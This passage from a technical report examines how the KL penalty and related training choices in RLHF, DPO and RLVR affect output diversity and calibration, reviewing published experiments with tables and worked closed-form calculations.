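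The RLHF models gave substantially less varied outputs for the same prompt than the SFT models did. Their outputs for different prompts also became more alike on some measures. The KL penalty was active throughout, so it did not prevent this loss of diversity. But the main comparison is between RLHF and SFT at one value of β, so it doesn't show how much more diversity would have been lost without the penalty.

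Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, made the same comparison with newer models. One of their measures is the share of short word sequences that are distinct across ten outputs for one prompt:

| Model | Summaries, SFT | Summaries, RLHF | Instructions, SFT | Instructions, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
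| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

On summaries, RLHF removed between 36% and 67% of the variety in wording. On general instructions, the loss was at most 18%, and one model's wording became more varied. Outputs still became more similar in meaning in all eight cases, including that model's. The size of the loss appears to depend a good deal on the task and the reward.

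*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes the spread of next-token predictions from the variety of finished outputs, and finds that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reward-based training affect the two differently. SFT doesn't inherently narrow a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the text they are meant to match, and that SFT can bring a model closer to that text's variety whether it starts with too much or too little. Keeping all of the reference model's variety is therefore not always the right goal.

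### What changes when β changes

Removing the KL penalty altogether can severely reduce the diversity of a model's outputs. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) replaces PPO with a simpler loop in which the model writes a batch of answers, a reward model picks the best, and supervised training makes that answer more likely, with a KL penalty added to the loss. The paper compares two runs from LLaMA 7B that differed only in the KL coefficient. The run with a coefficient of zero reached the highest reward, but its answers were very similar across prompts. When the coefficient was 0.35, the reward levelled off slightly lower, and the similarity between answers stayed close to the original LLaMA's.

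The collapse was easy to recognise from common symptoms such as apologies attached to refusals, invented claims of belonging to a large technology company's support team, and irrelevant platitudes at the end of every answer. Mukobi and colleagues measured it by comparing pairs of answers drawn from the same set of prompts, using METEOR, a machine translation score that rates the overlap between two texts. This detects stock phrases that recur across prompts, but it is a much weaker test of whether the model would answer one question in several ways.

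The result is also weaker evidence for the usual anchor than it looks, because SuperHF penalises the forward KL instead of the reverse KL. In a sweep of KL coefficients from 0 to 0.5 with five random seeds, Mukobi and colleagues found that a wider range of coefficients gave both high reward and low similarity between outputs when training began from an instruction-tuned model.

When Sun and colleagues raised β from 0.05 to 0.075 on Gemma 2B with the usual penalty, the outputs became more varied and the reward fell. The range is narrow and includes no run at zero, but the direction matches the closed form's prediction.

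Sun and colleagues also found a way to increase variety without lowering the reward-model score. They trained a small network to predict the language model's next internal state, and gave the model a bonus when the prediction was poor and the model had chosen a token other than its most likely one. The bonus shrinks as a choice becomes familiar. On Gemma 2B's summaries, the share of distinct sequences rose from 0.21 to 0.28, and the reward-model score rose from 0.90 to 0.95. The SFT model's share was 0.40, so the bonus recovered only part of the lost diversity. By contrast, a larger β restrains every departure from the reference, including the ones that improve answers.

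### Changing the direction of the penalty

If the reverse KL penalises dropped answers too lightly, another divergence might do better. Wang and colleagues tested several divergences in versions of DPO, using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless preference dataset. They sampled 25 responses per prompt and used self-BLEU to measure how much the responses overlapped. They also measured accuracy, meaning how often the model distinguished the preferred answer in a pair from the rejected one.

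| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.880 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.878 |
| α-divergence, 0.3 | 59.77% | 12.85 | 0.849 |
| α-divergence, 0.5 | 61.72% | 12.90 | 0.841 |
| α-divergence, 0.7 | 57.42% | 12.98 | 0.839 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.834 |

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both models with their average, and the α-divergences run from the reverse KL at 0 to the forward KL at 1. Variety rises steadily towards the forward KL. But the forward-KL model's accuracy was close to the 50% that guessing would give, so it had learned little about the preferences. Much of its extra variety may be variety that training had not yet removed. Showing that the direction itself matters would require comparing the penalties at equal accuracy, for instance by choosing a separate β for each. Jensen–Shannon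 comes closest to that comparison, and its gain in variety is very small.

The other divergences are also harder to use in reinforcement learning. When Wang and colleagues put a forward-KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty into the reward for PPO, training became unstable because the penalty's values fluctuated much more than the reverse KL's. They had to move the penalty into a separate loss term.

### Giving variety its own weight

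Slocum and colleagues kept the direction of the KL penalty but weighted its entropy part separately. With β fixed at 0.1, increasing the entropy weight α raises the ideal DPO model's probabilities to the power β/α and rescales them to sum to 1. If the ideal DPO model splits two answers 99–1, doubling α from 0.1 to 0.2 changes the split to about 91–9.

Raising the ordinary sampling temperature also makes outputs more varied, but it acts one token at a time, and slightly unlikely tokens accumulate over a long answer into nonsense. When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor, the DPO model kept naming the doctor Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4, its stories varied more but contained fragments that were not words. Training with a doubled entropy weight produced new names and plots with much less damage to the text.

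In the main comparison, Slocum and colleagues trained a Mistral 7B chat model and sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They plotted three measures of quality against three measures of variety. In all nine pairings, their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature. In six of them, it beat every sampling method they tried, including those that cut off unlikely tokens.

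Variety also helped on difficult mathematics. They trained another Mistral 7B model on general preference data and sampled 128 solutions to each problem, counting a problem as solved if any sample was right. On easy and medium problems, plain DPO did best. On the hard problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the entropy-weighted model beat DPO by 10% and DPO with a raised temperature by 4%. It matched DPO's 128-sample result with only 84 samples.

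These gains came without any change in β. A larger α weakens both the reward and the pull towards the reference, so the results fit the view that preference training reduces variety mainly because the reward is too strong relative to the entropy term. They also show a drawback of correcting this, since concentrating on the likeliest answer works better when a few samples are enough to solve a problem.

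### Do judges prefer typical text?

The reward may discourage variety even when annotators try to be fair. Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this problem typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports their finding that annotators tend to favour responses to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more preference data does not remove the bias, because even a perfectly estimated reward would include it.

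The closed form shows how this interacts with the anchor. Suppose the reward is an answer's quality plus a small bonus, τ · ln π_ref(y), for being likely under the reference model. The ideal model is then

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + τ/β) · exp( quality(y)/β )

The bonus makes training widen the gaps between the reference's answer probabilities. If the reference splits 60–40 between two answers and τ is 0.1, the bonus gives the likelier answer an advantage of 0.04, so judges choose it 51% of the time. At a β of 0.1, the exponent is 2 and the split becomes 69–31. At a β of 0.01, the exponent is 11 and the split becomes about 99–1. A bias too small to notice in any one judgement can therefore almost eliminate the minority answer and make the trained model's outputs more typical than the reference's.

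If judges' taste is the cause, a model may still know the alternatives that it no longer produces. *Verbalized Sampling*, which Zhang and colleagues propose, relies on that knowledge and needs no retraining. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the user asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and then picks one at random according to the stated probabilities.

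*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds that instruction-tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls when prompts required an even spread over several options. On some prompts, the most likely option led its rival by more than 14 nats before sampling, making it over a million times as likely. Even a temperature of 2 would leave the rival with less than one chance in a thousand. The paper traces the failure to instruction-focused post-training. After that training, the models can still describe the spread in writing, but sampling the same prompt repeatedly does not reproduce it.

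Human taste cannot be the whole explanation, however. RLVR has no judges, and models trained with it lose variety too.

### Better at one attempt, worse at many

In RLVR, researchers usually look for lost variety with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

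Suppose a model solves one problem 40% of the time and another 5% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 95% and lowers the second to 0.1%. Pass@1, the average success rate on one attempt, rises from 22.5% to about 48%. With 64 attempts, the original model almost always solves the first problem and solves the second 96% of the time, so its pass@64 is 98%. The trained model still solves the first but solves the second only 6% of the time, so its pass@64 is 53%.

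Training can easily fail to improve the model on the second problem. If the model makes 16 attempts at it, there is a 44% chance that all of them fail, in which case the model learns nothing from them about how to solve it. Meanwhile, learning from the first problem changes the parameters that both problems share.

### An experiment on the type of divergence

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, provide the most detailed test of the anchor in RLVR. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write SQL database queries on problems from the BIRD benchmark. They then tested it on other BIRD problems, on Spider (a second SQL benchmark with different databases), and on mathematics, which was not part of the training.

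Their baselines, GRPO and DAPO, have no KL penalty. GRPO is a common RLVR algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each answer relative to the group's average reward. DAPO is a variant that allows larger increases in token probabilities and samples prompts differently. A further run, RKL, adds the usual reverse-KL penalty to DAPO's settings, with a coefficient of 0.01.

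Their own method, DPH-RL, trains the model differently on problems it has already mastered. Before training, the model attempts each of the 8,958 problems eight times, and the 2,248 it gets right at least six times count as mastered. On the rest, the model trains on reward alone. On the mastered problems, it receives no reward, only a penalty for moving away from stored correct answers that the original model gave. The penalty is either the forward KL, with a coefficient of 0.01, or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, with a coefficient of 0.2.

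The table gives percentages. "Greedy" is accuracy when the model always picks the most likely next token. The last column is pass@k averaged over six mathematics tests, with k between 8 and 64.

| Model | BIRD, greedy | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
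| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| DAPO with reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL on mastered problems | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon on mastered problems | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

The first column rises by at least 16 points in every trained model, while pass@16 falls in all of them. Comparing DAPO with and without the reverse KL penalty comes closest to isolating the effect of the usual anchor. The penalty leaves greedy accuracy essentially unchanged on both SQL benchmarks and adds three to four points of pass@16. On mathematics, the model trained with the penalty does worse than the one trained without it.

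Li and colleagues conclude that the reverse KL protects the training task but makes forgetting elsewhere worse than having no penalty. Their figures support the claim about forgetting only for mathematics. On Spider, the anchored model matches GRPO and beats DAPO. The largest mathematical loss is on a set of olympiad problems, where pass@16 is 33.8% with the penalty and 44.4% without. On AIME, a competition with 30 problems, the gap of nearly seven points is two problems. The researchers ran each method three times on the SQL task and selected the model with the best pass@16 on BIRD, which may also have favoured performance there over other tasks.

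Li and colleagues also measured forgetting directly. They took the problems that the original model had solved within eight attempts and counted how many the trained model could still solve. Models trained with the reverse KL or with no penalty could still solve only about 85%. The reverse-KL model retained a high share on BIRD, but on Spider it did about as badly as GRPO.

The effects were smaller with other models. With a 32-billion-parameter model that already specialised in SQL, GRPO lowered Spider's pass@16 only from 93.6% to 92.4%. Training on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-Math 7B's average pass@k from 65.4% to about 68% with or without the reverse KL, and to more than 70% with both versions of DPH-RL. On the same task, Llama's average fell from 55.1% to 51.8% with GRPO, 49.6% with the reverse KL, and a little over 54% with DPH-RL. RLVR therefore doesn't always lower pass@k, and the usual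 anchor made little difference on Qwen and may have done some harm on Llama.

### Is it the divergence or the rehearsal?

Besides using a different divergence, DPH-RL applies the penalty to different problems than the usual anchor does, and calculates it on stored answers instead of the model's current ones. For the forward KL, this amounts to continued supervised training on old correct answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the method as a form of experience replay, in which a model revisits earlier successes while it learns.

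Another set of their training runs, which used α-divergences, helps to separate these explanations. They still applied the penalty to the mastered problems and kept the coefficient at 0.01. At α = 0.2, the divergence is close to the reverse KL.

| Penalty | Applied to | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | all problems | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| α-divergence, 0.2 | mastered problems | 80.1 | 57.9 |
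| α-divergence, 0.5 | mastered problems | 82.5 | 56.6 |
| α-divergence, 0.8 | mastered problems | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| Forward KL | mastered problems | 85.7 | 61.0 |

Moving a nearly reverse KL penalty to stored answers on mastered problems recovers more than nine points on mathematics but none on Spider. Then switching to the forward KL adds about three points on mathematics and nearly six on Spider. Most of the protection against forgetting mathematics, the unrelated skill, therefore seems to come from where and how the penalty was applied, while most of the improvement on Spider, the related SQL task, seems to come from the penalty's direction.

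Rehearsal also needs very little data. Li and colleagues counted a problem as mastered only if the model solved it in all eight attempts, and 692 problems qualified. With the Jensen–Shannon penalty applied to those alone, pass@16 on Spider was 87.2%, more than ten points above DAPO. This makes sense because once every answer in a group is correct, none scores above the average, so GRPO gets no training signal from the reward. Training on other problems can still shift the model's behaviour on mastered ones, and only the penalty resists that shift.

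The strength of the penalty also matters. Raising the Jensen–Shannon coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 and then 0.2 increased pass@16 from 80.8% to 83.8% and then 84.1% on Spider, and from 68.1% to 70.9% and then 72.4% on BIRD. For small changes in probability, this divergence is a quarter as large as the KL, so a coefficient of 0.2 is comparable to a KL coefficient of about 0.05. The reverse KL coefficient was set to only 0.01 because, in a separate sweep, values above 0.02 kept the model from outperforming DAPO on the training task. Restricting the penalty to mastered problems allows a stronger penalty.

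At the other extreme, Li and colleagues applied both the reward and the Jensen–Shannon penalty to all 8,958 problems. This run had the highest pass@16 of any, 76.6% on BIRD and 90.3% on Spider, but the lowest greedy accuracy on BIRD, 57.4%. A strong enough anchor can apparently preserve nearly all the variety that pass@k measures, though accuracy on single attempts then improves less.

### Does the objective specify collapse, or does training cause it?

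GX-Chen and colleagues, who blame the objective and not the optimiser, propose changing the rewards so that the ideal model is varied. They choose one good answer z as a benchmark, and give every other answer y whose reward passes a threshold the new reward

r(z) + β · ln( π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) )

In the closed form, π_ref(y) then cancels, and all the good answers end up with the same probability. In the earlier mathematics problem, the correct methods had probabilities of 9% and 1%. With a β of 0.1 and the more common method as the benchmark, the rarer method's reward rises from 1 to 1.22. GX-Chen and colleagues found that the change improved both quality and variety in language models and in models that generate molecules, whichever direction of the KL they used. They changed the target and kept the rest of the training the same, so this is good evidence that the usual objective contributes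 to the loss of diversity.

But the objective cannot explain every loss of diversity. Training can also distort the ratio between equally rewarded answers, which the ideal model would keep. A simple version of the same problem has three outcomes, the two correct methods and a wrong answer. Each outcome has one adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Training follows the exact gradient of expected reward, with no penalty and no sampling error. Both correct methods earn the same reward, but each one's score rises at a rate proportional to its current probability, so the more common method's lead grows. The ratio between the two starts at 9 to 1 and reaches about 73 to 1 at 90% accuracy and about 240 to 1 at 99%.

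Sampling makes the loss of diversity worse. At the starting probabilities, the 16 attempts in an update include the common method but not the rare one about 67% of the time, and the reverse less than 4% of the time. A correct method that the model doesn't sample gets no reward, and it loses probability as the other method gains.

In principle the anchor should restore the 9-to-1 ratio. In the same simplified setting, we can compare how strongly each penalty pulls an answer's score back up:

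reverse KL: β · π(y) · [ ln( π_ref(y)/π(y) ) + KL( π ‖ π_ref ) ]

forward KL: β · ( π_ref(y) − π(y) )

The reverse KL's pull on an answer is multiplied by the answer's current probability, so it weakens as the answer becomes rarer. Suppose the reference model uses one correct method 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and training has pushed the second down to one in a million. The forward KL then pulls it back more than 8,000 times as hard as the reverse KL. The α-divergences fall in between, with a pull that fades more slowly as α rises, which matches the order of the Spider results. The dispute is also less stark than it first appears, because the usual anchor can slow a collapse while an answer is still common but has almost no power to reverse one.

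Li and colleagues found strong evidence that training can destroy variety that the objective would keep. They built a model that wrote SQL solutions in five recognisable styles, trained it with either a reverse-KL or a forward-KL penalty, and sampled 32 answers per question. The original model used all five styles. After GRPO with the reverse-KL penalty, most answers were in one style, while the forward-KL penalty preserved much more of the variety.

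Whether the reverse-KL objective favors collapse to one style depends on what the model could learn. Suppose one of five styles is right 60% of the time and the others 50%, and the model initially uses each equally often. If it can learn to pick out the correct answers within every style, the ideal model uses the best style about 23% of the time and each of the others about 19%. Collapse to one style would then be a failure of training. If the model can control only the style, the ten-point advantage in accuracy becomes a difference in average reward, and at a β of 0.01 the ideal model multiplies the better style's odds by about 22,000. Collapse would then be what the objective specifies. Measuring each style's accuracy before and after training would help distinguish the two cases.

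*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity to training for too long. The three-outcome calculation is consistent with this, since going from 90% to 99% accuracy more than triples the imbalance between methods. In the SQL experiments, GRPO's pass@8 on BIRD fell gradually as training went on. With the reverse KL, it held up on BIRD but declined gradually on Spider. If overtraining is the main cause, stopping earlier would preserve diversity without any anchor. One participant in the online discussion of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* argued similarly that the step limit in a well-tuned PPO could replace the penalty, but only for training that moves the model a little. Long RLVR runs move it much further.

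A direct test would take a model that has already collapsed and train it further with a larger reverse-KL coefficient. If the old coefficient was too small, the missing answers should begin to return. If their probability is so low that the penalty barely acts on them, they should stay missing until training supplies them again, as rehearsal on stored answers does.

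## Does the anchor keep the model's probabilities calibrated?

At the strengths developers normally use, it does not. Preference-trained models are often overconfident even though their training included a KL penalty. In the most direct test, a larger β limited the damage without preventing it. What the training rewards seems to matter more, and supervised training with no penalty at all can repair much of the loss. Confidence here means the probability a model gives to an answer, or the share of its samples that contain that answer. (Confidence that a model puts into words can behave quite differently.)

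### Before and after post-training

The best-known evidence is two plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI recorded the probability GPT-4 gave to each of the letters A to D on a subset of MMLU, and compared each probability with how often answers given that probability were correct. The pretrained model was highly calibrated. Post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, made its calibration significantly worse.

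The plots compare GPT-4 only before and after post-training, with no SFT-only model in between and no second run at another β, so they can't show whether calibration would have worsened more without a KL penalty. The loss could have come from any stage of post-training, which also included extra safety prompts and rewards from classifiers that checked whether GPT-4 refused the right requests. However, GPT-4's accuracy on TruthfulQA improved greatly after RLHF.

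The size of the error also depends on the model and the exam. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. Answers that GPT-3.5 gave similar probabilities were right only 55% of the time.

These tests use multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single token. Nakkiran and colleagues extended the comparison to open-ended questions, using the repeated-sampling measure described earlier. Many of the post-trained models they tested were miscalibrated, usually towards overconfidence. With step-by-step reasoning, the post-trained models were underconfident on grade-school mathematics but overconfident on a harder set based mainly on competition problems. Their theory relies on the log loss, so it gives no reason to expect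 calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, though it doesn't rule it out.

They also point out that an overconfident model's calibration error cannot exceed its error rate, because confidence stops at 100%. A model that is right 95% of the time can be overconfident by at most five percentage points on average, however much training has sharpened its probabilities. A model can therefore look better calibrated after training only because it has become more accurate.

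Post-training does not always make a model overconfident. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) found that Meta's own post-trained Llama 3.1 8B had decent calibration in their tests, and partly for that reason they used a version trained with the Tülu recipe instead. Their paper, *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, still calls poor calibration a universal issue across preference-trained models.

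### What happens when β is larger

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test. With the same Pythia model, preference data and divergences as in their diversity experiment, they set β to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 and tracked the ECE during training. The ECE rose as training went on, but it rose less with a larger β.

Wang and colleagues gave Pythia two replies to each prompt, one that a rater had chosen and one that the rater had rejected, and converted the model's scores for the two into probabilities. Calibration here means that when the model gives a reply a 70% probability, raters prefer it 70% of the time. Pythia was not answering factual questions, so a model could do well on this test and still be badly overconfident about facts such as the names of capital cities.

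The closed form explains why β should matter so much for this task. DPO computes a preference probability from β times how much the gap between the two replies' log-probabilities has changed from the reference. It fits this probability to the raters' choices with a log loss, so the probability is calibrated at the optimum. But training multiplies the model's odds of generating one reply over the other by the raters' odds to the power 1/β, as described earlier.

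Suppose raters prefer one reply to another 70% of the time and the reference model gives both replies equal probability. The ideal DPO model gives the preferred reply 72% at a β of 0.9, 94% at 0.3 and 99.98% at 0.1. Only the result at a β of 0.9 is close to the raters' 70%. These figures use the probabilities of whole replies, whereas Wang and colleagues normalised their scores first, so they are not directly comparable with that study's ECE.

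The useful values of β are also well outside the usual range, since even the weakest anchor in this test is at the strong end of that range. The test does not distinguish the effect of the anchor from the effect of staying close to the base model by other means. Stopping early would also have limited the ECE, because it rose with the number of training steps.

Later experiments that vary β and measure anything like calibration are rare. The nearest is *Where to Look* (2026), which tests whether models can explore a scene until they reach a target viewpoint, and therefore whether they know when to stop. Its researchers began with an SFT model and trained it further with GRPO:

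| Model | Tasks completed | Wrong stops |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 24.8% | 2.4% |
| GRPO, β = 0.05 | 15.0% | 10.9% |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 9.4% | 23.5% |

The stronger penalty again did less harm, but here reinforcement learning made the model worse at the task itself. When the reward pushes a model in a bad direction, anything that slows the movement helps, and leaving the SFT model alone would have helped most. The result is weak evidence for a specific link between the anchor and calibration, also because the comparison covered only two values of β and did not measure ECE.

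### Changing the entropy weight instead

Slocum and colleagues also tested calibration on MMLU and TruthfulQA, using the probabilities of the answer letters. They trained Mistral 7B as in their mathematics experiment, with β set to 0.1 and different entropy weights α, and compared the results with the initial SFT model. They call that SFT model the base model, but this report calls it a reference model.

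Plain DPO, in which α equals β, made calibration significantly worse than the SFT model's on both tests. As α increased, the ECE fell and soon dropped below the SFT model's, while accuracy stayed about the same as with DPO. Values of α slightly above β gave higher accuracy and a lower ECE.

The anchor did not produce this improvement, since a larger α also weakens the pull towards the reference. For a one-letter answer, a larger α has, in the ideal case, the same effect as raising the DPO model's sampling temperature, which needs no retraining. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that raising the temperature works well for single tokens.

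At α = 1, the ideal model roughly matches the raters' preferences, so it is calibrated to their opinions. If 80% of raters believe a misconception, a model that assigns it 80% probability matches the raters perfectly but is badly wrong about the facts. The gains on MMLU and TruthfulQA probably come from undoing excess sharpness in general.

### Why overconfidence spreads to wrong answers

Xiao and colleagues use preference collapse to explain why training on chat preferences affects a model's answers to multiple-choice exams. In their account, a model trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies comes to favour the preferred reply more strongly than the raters did. The same exaggeration carries over to new pairs of replies, and then to the letters of an exam question, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not that option is right.

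This can happen even when the reward is perfectly accurate. Suppose that, on a large set of questions with two possible answers, the reference model gives its preferred answer a probability of 70% and is right 70% of the time. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model could adjust its probabilities for each question separately, training would raise the correct answer's probability every time. Accuracy and confidence would both approach 100%, and the model would be calibrated.

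On new questions, the model doesn't know which 30% it has wrong. If it had a good way to tell, it would presumably be less confident on those questions already. What can carry over from training is a general change in how strongly it backs its favourite. If p is the probability of the favourite, the average reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

This keeps rising until p reaches 1. A forecaster who earns points only for correct answers should always give the likeliest one, so more certainty always earns more reward. With the penalty, the best value satisfies

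ln( p/(1 − p) ) = ln(0.7/0.3) + 0.4/β

At a β of 0.1, p is 99.2%, but the model is still right 70% of the time, so it is overconfident by 29 points. The divergence is only about 0.32 nats per question. Even at a β of 1, p is nearly 78%, and keeping it at 75% or below would take a β of about 1.6.

The log loss, by contrast, is a proper scoring rule, so it is lowest on average when the model's probability is exactly 70%. Supervised training therefore penalises a general increase in certainty that the facts do not support, while a reward for correctness encourages it. The anchor resists this increase only because it is a change, and it would resist a move towards better calibration just as much.

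In preference training on chat, the anchor may not even do that for exam questions, because the penalty doesn't cover them unless they are among the training prompts.

### The same data under three kinds of training

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared supervised training, GRPO and DPO, starting each from Qwen3 4B Instruct. They trained the model with each method for 1,600 steps on the same material, with 5,000 examples per task from seven benchmarks covering reading comprehension, news classification, common sense, mathematics and trivia.

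On the classification tasks, they used the model's probability for its chosen label, rescaled so that the allowed labels add up to 1. On mathematics and trivia, they let the model answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. They also calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The averages over the seven tasks were:

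| Qwen3 4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO, β = 0.001 | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT was far better for calibration than the other two methods, and it was the only one of the three with no reference model in its loss. Moving the model away from its starting point improved calibration because the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning and was badly overconfident. An anchor to such a model would mainly preserve the overconfidence.

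Xie and colleagues say that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence, but their results are more mixed. Both methods lowered the ECE. DPO also lowered the AUROC, while GRPO left it almost unchanged. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrowed the gap between accuracy and a confidence already near 100%. This fits GRPO well, since accuracy rose by 2.4 points and the ECE fell by 2.8. With DPO, accuracy rose by 3.1 points and the ECE fell by 4.6, so accuracy may explain only part of the change.

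The comparison is a better test of the loss functions than of the anchor, because GRPO and DPO used different values of β and the experiments varied neither. SFT also had an advantage because its examples included solutions labelled correct or incorrect, so it learned the yes-or-no judgement directly under the log loss. In most of the DPO pairs, the preferred answer was the correct label and the rejected answer was a random wrong label, so the correct answer wins every comparison. The ideal DPO model therefore becomes completely certain of the correct answer at any β, and the anchor only slows the approach to that certainty.

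Extreme confidence makes it harder to use a model's confidence to decide when it should look something up. Xie and colleagues let the model look up documents for a trivia question whenever its confidence fell below a chosen threshold. Before SFT, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because so few answers had a confidence in between. After SFT, the same change increased it from under 2% to over 83%. At a threshold of 0.7, the SFT model used lookups on 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain it would have gotten from using them on every question.

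### Can reinforcement learning reward calibration?

Xie and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning inherently sharpens a model's probabilities, because even a small advantage in reward accumulates over many updates. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that the sharpening depends on the reward and on a detail of the algorithm.

They studied events with random outcomes, where the right response is a probability. The model outputs the probability that an event will happen, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. This reward is the negative log loss, so reporting honest probabilities maximizes the reward on average.

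In a simulation, they assigned 10,000 questions to 20 categories, each with its own chance of a "yes". They then trained a minimal model to choose a probability between 1% and 99% for each category. In a second experiment, they trained Qwen3 4B on results from a real laboratory screen to predict whether disturbing a gene would strongly affect a measured property of cells. RLOO in the table is a simple algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group.

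| Algorithm | ECE, simulation | ECE, gene screen |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

The division in the table is a standard step in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This makes the gap between good and bad answers similar in size for every group, which removes the information needed for calibration.

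Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and half the answers in a group predict 70% and half predict 90%. The 90% answers score 0.25 higher when the event happens and 1.10 lower when it doesn't, an average of about 0.15 lower, so training without the division favours 70%. With the division, the 90% answers score +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't. Their average is 0.7 − 0.3, or +0.4, so GRPO reinforces them. By the same reasoning, GRPO then favours 99% over 90%. In the simulation, GRPO ended at the highest or lowest available probability for every category.

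Accuracy does not reveal the overconfidence. When predictions were judged only by which side of 50% they fell on, all four algorithms were right on 75% of the simulated questions and on 67% or 68% of the gene questions. Bereket and Leskovec also found that PPO's limit on the size of each update had no effect on calibration, whether they set it loosely or very tightly, so a model can become extremely overconfident even when each update is small.

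The reward in these experiments directly trains a number that the model writes, unlike the rewards in RLHF and ordinary RLVR. The experiments still show that reinforcement learning can produce calibrated forecasts with the right reward.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes adding a penalty to the RLHF reward to discourage inflated confidence. The penalty is the absolute difference between the model's probability for its chosen answer and 1 if the answer is correct, or 0 if it is not. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.42 at 70% confidence but 0.30 at 100% confidence. The term therefore encourages overconfidence whenever the model is right more than half the time. Squaring the difference fixes this. The average penalty becomes 0.21 at 70% confidence, which is the lowest possible, and 0.30 at 100%. Both versions require the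 correct answer, which is rarely available for open-ended text.

### Can calibration be restored afterwards?

The simplest way to repair calibration is temperature scaling, which divides the model's log-odds by a temperature T chosen to minimise calibration error on questions with known answers. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence without changing which answer ranks first.

Whether temperature scaling can restore calibration depends on how training changed the probabilities. In the closed-form solution, training adds the reward gap divided by β to the reference model's log-odds, whereas temperature scaling divides the resulting log-odds by the temperature. Suppose a reward gap of 0.2 at a β of 0.1 has raised one group of answers from 70% to 94.5% and another from 90% to 98.5%. No single temperature can restore both groups, since a temperature of 3.36 brings the first back to 70% but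 lowers the second to 78%.

If the reward instead favours typical text, as in the earlier account of biased judges, training multiplies the reference model's log-odds by 1 + τ/β. Temperature scaling can then restore every probability exactly by dividing the log-odds by the same number. So how well temperature scaling works roughly indicates how much of the damage was general sharpening.

Xiao and colleagues tested temperature scaling and their own method, calibration-aware fine-tuning, on four models with notably poor calibration after preference training. The basic form of their method is supervised training on the correct answer letter, with no KL penalty. Adding a term that targets the ECE directly made little difference. They trained on 3,000 questions from MMLU and two other exams, and tested on 2,000 more from the same exams and on ARC-Challenge, a science exam not in the training data.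 The table gives the ECE.

| Model | Same exams: before | Temperature | Fine-tuning | ARC: before | Temperature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
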